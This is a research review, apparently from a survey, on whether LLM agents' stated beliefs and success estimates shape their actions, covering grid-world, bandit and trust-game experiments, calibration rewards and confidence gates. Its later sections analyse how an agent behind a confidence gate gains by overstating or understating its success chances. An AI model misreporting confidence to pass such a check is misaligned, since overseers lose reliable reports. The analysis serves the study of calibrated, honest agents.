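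In 753 decisions the agent wrote a sentence that clearly announced its final move, and in nearly all of them its preferred move had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. If agents on real tasks behave similarly, a success estimate written late in the reasoning may come after the choice it appears to justify, in which case it can't have caused that choice. But an estimate's late timing alone doesn't prove that the choice was already made, because an agent can still change course. Even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases, so the settling point can only be identified in retrospect.

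The agent rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred move. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the agent after each sentence whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

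This shows that the agent can make its plan worse without misreporting its immediate surroundings. Beliefs may still have played a part, because choosing a route also depends on facts the six questions leave out, such as how far away the key is and which corridor leads to it. The agent's answers also helped predict when it would drop a best move. Adding them to a predictor based on the agent's confidence and progress raised average precision from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for a random ranking.

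The three cases in which the agent reported a wall and moved towards it anyway are more direct evidence, but they come from a set that the researchers had selected for failures. The researchers also asked about the walls in separate passes. Asking whether moving left will hit a wall draws the agent's attention to the fact it needs, so it may answer correctly even if it hadn't worked out or used that fact when choosing its move.

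### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

The researchers then changed the agent's reasoning to test whether its choice would change too. They took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and had the agent choose. On average, the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the original decision. Telling the agent to disregard the added reasoning changed its choice in 5.8% of cases.

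The researchers could produce a similar effect by appending a one-sentence remark that the agent should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice.

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

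These edits show that the written reasoning strongly influences the choice. They don't show that the agent's values or its beliefs about the grid do, because the added sentence names the move, and an agent could follow it as it would an instruction. A better test would insert a false statement about the grid, such as that there is a wall where there is none, and leave the agent to work out what to do. For success estimates, the equivalent would be to insert "this approach has a 20% chance of working" without recommending an alternative.

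Editing the activations mostly failed to produce the intended move. The researchers added a vector associated with a particular move to the activations of up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. The agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with a random vector of the same size. Copying a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Copying all the activations for those tokens produced it in at most 20.8% of cases.

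This result suggests that the agent doesn't use some information that a probe can read, but the researchers may have edited the wrong tokens. They chose those 12 tokens because a predictor could read how decided the agent was from their activations (a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true value). Which move the agent favours is a separate matter, and those tokens may be a poor place to change it. The researchers say that the information could still affect the choice in ways their edits missed. They also had no vector known to work on this model, so they couldn't check that their method could have succeeded. Steering did change how often Gemma abstained, so the failure here may be specific to this model, this site or these vectors.

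### Calculating the values and choosing something else

Measurement error is less likely when a model writes out the value of each option. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own unknown average. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible and must divide them between buttons that have paid well and buttons it knows little about.

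The researchers had Gemma2 27B write out a standard algorithm for this problem, called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), and use it to choose buttons. UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with every press. In the researchers' worked examples, the bonus is 1/√n after n presses. If green has averaged 0.6 over four presses and red gave 0.3 on its only press, green scores 1.1 and red scores 1.3, so UCB picks red.

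| Button | Average reward | Presses | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Red | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

UCB presses red because red might be better than its single result suggests. It gives every unpressed button an infinite value, so it tries each button once before repeating any.

Over 64 games, the model correctly identified the button with the highest value 87% of the time. It pressed that button in only 21% of those cases, a mismatch Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. In 58%, it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried, which they call the greedy choice. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 64%.)

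By these definitions, the greedy and optimal choices can differ only while some button is still untried. The model had therefore applied the rule correctly and worked out that it should press a new button, but then pressed one it had already tried. This is stronger evidence of a failure to act on its own conclusion than the grid-world gap, because the model wrote out the values itself.

It is weaker evidence that the model ignores its estimates of reward. A UCB value includes a bonus for exploring, so it isn't the reward the player expects from the next press. A model that keeps choosing the best button it knows may be following its reward estimates too closely. Consistent with this, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as UCB when it had to try every button at the start. Once it had some information about every option, it mostly chose sensibly.

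The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gives a better example of choices that don't depend on reward. The researchers showed it histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, and it tended to pick that button even when its reward was low. It chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. An accurate estimate of each button's reward would hardly help an agent that copies its own past actions. The same habit could make a software agent keep rerunning a command that has already failed.

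Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, chose a button, and received the game's rewards as training feedback. After training, both models earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. The smaller model also tried more of the buttons, and when the history contained few repetitions, the share of its choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. With an extra reward for pressing untried buttons, it tried about 70% of the buttons instead of 50%.

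According to the paper's abstract, training narrows the knowing-doing gap. However, the researchers measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the two smaller ones, and their main results include no figure for the gap after training. The training clearly improved the models' choices, but it is harder to tell whether it did so by making the models act on their calculations or by teaching them to explore more regardless of what they had calculated.

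A separate experiment shows that the second route is possible. Models trained to imitate UCB's choices did about as well as UCB, whether or not their training included the written calculations. The models trained without the calculations learned to press the right buttons without writing down any values.

### Beliefs about a character's behaviour

Researchers also use language models to simulate people in social experiments, and want to know in advance how the simulated people will behave. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked models to predict this and then ran the simulation. They used the trust game, in which one player has $10 and decides how much to send to another. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust.

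Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played the first player as 50 different characters. Separately, the models ranked groups of people, such as age groups or education levels, by how much they would trust or send. The researchers compared the predicted order with the order of the average amounts that characters in those groups actually sent. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one reverses the other.

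The results depended heavily on the wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median correlation over nine characteristics was 0.80 when the researchers asked about trust without mentioning the game, and 0 when they explained the game and asked for dollar amounts. For Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.83. Explaining the rules did not reliably help any of the models.

Mannekote and colleagues also put a model's own stated beliefs, or altered versions of them, in the role-playing prompt and measured how well the characters' behaviour matched the beliefs in the prompt.

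| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | about 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The altered beliefs mostly failed to shift behaviour as the original ones had, which is evidence against stated beliefs controlling it. The Llama models behaved more consistently with their own beliefs after reading them, but did not reliably adopt different ones. In the grid world, a sentence that named a move usually changed the choice, whereas here the prompt stated a general tendency and the model had to work out what it meant for one character's transfer.

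These correlations are very coarse. A characteristic with two groups, such as US citizenship, can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1, and one with three groups can only produce ±1 or ±0.5. With 50 characters, the order of two groups could reverse if a few transfers had gone differently, so small differences in the table mean little.

A mismatch here also isn't quite a conflict within the agent, because a model may believe that older people send more and still have one older character send little if that character is poor or suspicious. The second experiment avoids this problem by asking about one character at a time. The model predicted how much the character would send in each of up to six rounds against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. Errors mostly grew for later rounds, though Llama 3.1 8B's stayed flat or fell slightly with the two more generous partners. Since the partner's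 behaviour was fixed and known, the growing error came mostly from the model's failure to predict its own choices. This suggests that the plan an agent states at the start of a long task may be a poor guide to what it does many steps later, even when nothing unexpected happens.

### Stating a risk and then taking it

The most direct test would have an agent state the risk of an action and then decide whether to take it. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Yamin and colleagues and from Smolin and Wilder, who studied single decisions and asked for the risk and the decision in separate prompts. Models generally acted more often as the stated probability rose, and the most capable models were the most consistent.

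Smolin and Wilder also show how hard it is to say that a model has acted against its stated belief. In one of their examples, a model gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one otherwise, its expected gain is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, so the rejection looks like a mistake. But as with the coding contracts, the model may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or it may consistently require a higher probability than the payoffs justify.

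A consistent pattern of this kind should carry over to new decisions, and for strong models it did. Smolin and Wilder estimated a model's belief about each case from some of its answers, and learned how belief relates to choice from two wordings of the decision. They then predicted its choices under a third wording. They also tested this across subjects, for instance by using medical cases and a social game to predict choices about scientific forecasts. The predictions ranked cases almost perfectly for the most capable models, but for weaker models they were much less accurate than predictions that used examples of the same wording and subject.

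Stated probabilities can guide choices even when they are inconsistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of diabetes at 30% without knowing whether the patient exercises. It also states a 50% chance that the patient exercises, a 20% risk if so and a 50% risk if not. These numbers imply an overall risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%, not 30%. The models typically made much larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Yet the models whose probabilities best matched their decisions did not necessarily have the most consistent probabilities.

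The extra information that the models' decisions gave about who was ill also varied by task. It reduced prediction error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could pass all of these tests and still misreport its beliefs, because their method only shows whether some rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices.

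Gemma2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b are much weaker than the best current models, which may partly explain why words and actions conflicted in the grid world, the bandit problems and the trust game. But a strong model might act consistently with its stated estimate in a single decision and still not do so after forty tool calls, when the estimate is far back in its context and many smaller choices have already committed it to a plan.

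An experimenter could test this by copying an agent's run just before a risky step, such as a command that may delete files. One copy would state the probability of deletion, and the other would continue without the question. Repeating this at many steps would show whether the agent proceeds less often when its copy reports more risk. The experimenter could then add a recent backup in some runs. The backup makes deletion less harmful without changing its probability, so an agent that weighs risks should state the same probability and run the command more often.

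## Training and software that tie actions to success estimates

An agent that states a 30% chance of success may carry on exactly as it would at 90%. Developers can respond by training the model to state more accurate estimates, or by having the software around the model stop, retry or hand over the job when the estimate is low.

### Rewarding accurate statements

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q as well, and subtracted a squared-error penalty:

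reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If the true chance of being right is 0.3, the model does best by saying so.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right (30%) | Penalty if wrong (70%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The full reward discourages this. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest average reward. A logarithmic penalty is also proper but doesn't guarantee this. For an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 brings an average penalty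 of 0.61, about twice the 0.3 the model can expect for being right, so a deliberately wrong answer would get a higher reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

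The improvement partly carried over to six other question sets, where the average ECE was 0.21 with the penalty and 0.46 with the ordinary reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first helped much less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The model had to answer every question, so it could not act on a low estimate, but software could still use the estimates. Sampling several answers to each question and weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

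### An estimate with every action

Hathidara applies the squared-error penalty to the estimates of whole-task success that an agent writes in a tag after every action. Each estimate c should match

P(Y = 1 | h)

where Y is the attempt's final outcome and h is the history so far.

The training method, GRPO, already needs several attempts at each task, and their outcomes double as labels for the estimates. The agent makes six attempts, and every step inherits the outcome of its attempt. The main part of a step's reward r is 1 − (c − Y)². Training then makes the step more or less likely according to

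A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

where Ȳ is the success rate of the six attempts and r̄ is their average step reward. If all six attempts fail, the first term is zero, but the second still favours lower estimates. The agent can therefore learn which tasks it tends to fail even when it never solves them.

The reward also includes a small bonus for a readable tag and another to keep the estimates from collapsing to 0 or 1. In two of the four versions that Hathidara tested on a live agent, the second bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5. As a result, the agent earns the most reward by stating an estimate slightly closer to 0.5 than the true chance. If the true chance is 0.3, for example, the best statement is about 0.36. This may help explain why these two versions had a final ECE of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the two that instead rewarded distance from the group's average estimate.

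Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded attempts in ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop. The pooled AUROC of its success estimates rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, but the predictor that used only step number and output length did as well or better in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed what those two features could explain, the estimates had AUROCs of 0.63–0.81, compared with 0.48–0.53 before training. On WebShop, six scoring formulas gave similar results, so rewarding the estimate at all mattered more than which formula was used.

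### Foresight, difficulty and depth

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara calculated four AUROCs that differ only in which steps they compare.

| Measure | Comparison | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Easy tasks, promising attempts, position in the attempt |
| Between-task | Average estimates for different tasks | Easy tasks |
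| Within-task | Successes and failures at the same task | Promising attempts, position in the attempt |
| Depth-matched within-task | The same, at the same step number | Promising attempts |

Hathidara also calculated them for the first three steps alone, where the step number predicts almost nothing about the outcome. The next table shows results for live agents on 128 new ALFWorld tasks. The control was rewarded for success and for a readable tag, but not for accurate estimates.

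| | Untrained | Control | Four calibrated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| Mean estimate, all steps | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.08–0.16 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85–0.90 |
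| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The fall in ECE is large but mostly reflects lower estimates overall. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failures tend to run longer. Always answering 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the calibrated agents.

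The better ranking is more informative. It appears at the first step, before the agent has received any feedback, and comes mainly from distinguishing between tasks. Hathidara chose within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test in advance, and no version significantly improved it. The trained agent predicts earlier which tasks it will fail, but not which attempts at the same task will fail. Each version comes from a single training run.

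In TextWorld, the trained agent's within-task AUROC averaged 0.506 over the first three steps, up from 0.476. Hathidara interprets this early improvement as some emerging foresight, but 0.506 is still close to chance.

Hathidara measured the gain in "selective execution" in the table's last row by selecting steps from attempts that had run to the end, so nobody tested what happens when software stops the agent. Under a simpler rule, the agent would attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest early estimates. The untrained agent would then succeed on 36.2% of the tasks and the calibrated agents on 34.9% to 36.2%, so the untrained agent's estimates were already good enough for this use.

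### Did the actions change?

In ALFWorld the success rate barely changed, so training seems mainly to have changed the agent's success estimates rather than its actions. This isn't certain, because an agent can act differently and still succeed equally often. Comparing the trained and untrained agents' actions from identical histories would be a better test.

In TextWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, so its actions must have changed. But training also rewarded success directly, so the agent could have learned better actions without using its estimates to choose them. Similarly, the bandit-playing models could improve without acting on their calculations.

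The format makes it unlikely that the written estimate affects the agent's actions. The agent writes its action before the estimate, and the history it sees at the next step, as Hathidara defines it, contains actions and feedback but no earlier estimates. Changing a written 20% to 90% would therefore leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent must also choose an allowed action every turn and can't ask for help. The internal state behind the number might still influence the agent's actions.

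### When a high estimate earns permission

These training rewards don't depend on whether anyone lets the agent continue. Developers could instead train an agent behind a gate that runs a job only if the agent's stated estimate is at least 0.8. The agent would earn 1 for each job that passes the gate and succeeds, and lose the squared error of every estimate. A separate test run would supply the outcomes of jobs that the gate stops. For a job with a true success chance of 0.3, the agent would then have a higher expected reward if it stated 0.8 than if it stated 0.3.

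| Statement | Gate | Average reward from the job | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stops the job | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | Runs the job | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.16 |

If a job's true chance of success is 0.3, stating 0.8 adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the agent's penalty but gains it 0.30 from the job. The agent does best by stating exactly 0.8 for every job with a true chance between about 0.28 and 0.8. The gate then can't separate those jobs because they all have the same stated estimate, even though the penalty alone would make honest estimates the best choice.

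*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes the general problem that an expert who cares about the decision has an incentive to misreport unless the scoring rule compensates for that incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes first matching the forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's interests, so that both prefer the same action. An accuracy score can then be added, as long as it is too small to change the forecaster's preference.

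In the example, developers could subtract 4 from the agent's reward for each failure. A job with a 0.8 chance of success would then break even, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A job with a 0.3 chance would lose 2.5 on average, so the agent would have no reason to exaggerate. But if stopped jobs go unscored, the accuracy penalty can give the agent a reason to understate its chances. A job with a 0.82 chance earns 0.10 on average before the accuracy penalty, but an honest estimate incurs an average penalty of 0.15, so the agent would do better if the gate stopped the job. Halving the penalty would remove this incentive for that job.

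*The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that reports its confidence to the same user over two periods, and finds that concern for reputation isn't enough to make honest reporting an equilibrium. The agent may overstate or understate its confidence, depending on how much it values the future and what the user initially believes about it. These results apply to agents that pursue a reward strategically. Whether a language model learns to do so depends on its training, and adding software after training that gates actions on reported confidence does not by itself reward the model for exaggerating.

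### Retrying when confidence is low

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, connect estimates to actions without any training. At each step the agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. The framework then does two things with this information, which the researchers compare to fast and slow thinking:

1. **Memory:** it keeps the confidence and the explanation in the agent's context, where they can influence later steps.
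2. **Reflection:** if the confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.85, it discards the proposed action, asks the model to address its own stated doubts, and samples three new proposals.

For each distinct action, the software adds up the confidence of the new proposals to take it and divides by three, then chooses the action with the highest score. If two proposals are to open a drawer, at 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to go to the desk, at 0.95, the drawer scores 0.50 and the desk 0.32. The agent opens the drawer, although the proposal with the highest confidence was to go to the desk.

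The researchers tested each part separately on 140 tasks in each of two environments.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step, without confidence | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Confidence-triggered reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
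| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

On ALFWorld, the full method solved 20 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, and failed 5 that the ordinary agent solved. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the 5, the agent correctly found a pen, but after reflection it questioned whether the object was a pencil, and it moved on and ran out of steps.

It is less clear that the confidence estimates identified the steps that needed reflection, because reflection also adds extra samples, a vote and a written list of doubts, and no baseline applies all of these at randomly chosen steps. In separate tests with the full history in context, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the success rate from 87.9% to 92.1%, but it also left the trigger hardly selective, as the share of steps that triggered reflection rose from 35.5% to 77.3%.

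Reflection also raised the agent's confidence in over 90% of cases, and often by more in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the agent convinces itself that a bad plan is good. Software that treats higher confidence as proof of a repair would therefore mistake failing attempts for repaired ones.

Memory alone added only three successes out of 140 on ALFWorld, which is weak evidence that an agent uses the doubts in its context. *Nudgeability* (2026) tests this more directly by inserting expressions of confidence or doubt after identical reasoning. Across 18 combinations of model and task, inserting doubt made models delegate the problem to a tool more often, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions matched whether the model could solve the problem alone, 2 points more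 than with a random selection.

### Predicting success without touching the agent

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent alone. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), takes the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote during a run and summarizes them in 48 features. The features describe how these probabilities change between steps, how unstable they are within a step, what they look like at the start and end, and how long the run is. A logistic model turns the features x into an estimate:

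C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from earlier runs with known outcomes. A few hundred runs are enough, and a variant of the method drops features that add little.

| Question set | Stated confidence: ECE | HTC: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | HTC: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

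(The HTC figures are for the variant with fewer features.)

HTC has an advantage in calibration because it is trained on outcomes from the same question set, while the agent's stated confidence is not. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC brings the ECE close to zero but hardly improves the ranking, so it seems to have learned mainly how often the agent succeeds there.

On new questions, too, an HTC model can keep its ability to rank runs while its probabilities become inaccurate. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, as good as one trained on the exam itself, but its ECE was 0.504. A model trained on seven question sets together was better calibrated on an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, than a model trained directly on GAIA (ECE of 0.118 against 0.142), but it ranked runs less well (AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686).

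HTC scores a run after it has finished, and its output never enters the agent's context, so the score cannot affect what the agent did. In the dual-process framework, lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.1 would make the software discard the agent's next action.

### What a gate makes decision-driving

A software gate can make an agent's next step depend on any of these estimates. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues added one to a research system in which a planner divides a question among several search agents. If the planner's stated confidence is too low, the software holds back the search agents until the planner has revised its plan. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the system's model and the judge, the system's reports scored 51.97 out of 100, compared with 50.62 without the framework.

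Suppose a gate hands a software repair to a human whenever the agent's success estimate falls below 0.5. Changing the stated estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 changes who finishes the repair, even if the model would have proposed the same next command either way. The estimate is decision-driving for the combined system of model and software, although it may be a passive readout for the model. The same is true if the gate uses HTC's score, which the model never sees, or a value head's ranking of possible actions. An experiment on such a system should therefore record both what the model proposed and what the software allowed.

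The gate's effect also depends on its threshold. Hathidara's untrained agent gave a mean estimate of 0.48, while the calibrated versions averaged 0.08 to 0.16 and solved about as many tasks. A threshold of 0.4 could let through much of the untrained agent's work but stop most of the calibrated versions' work, so developers would have to choose a new threshold after training.
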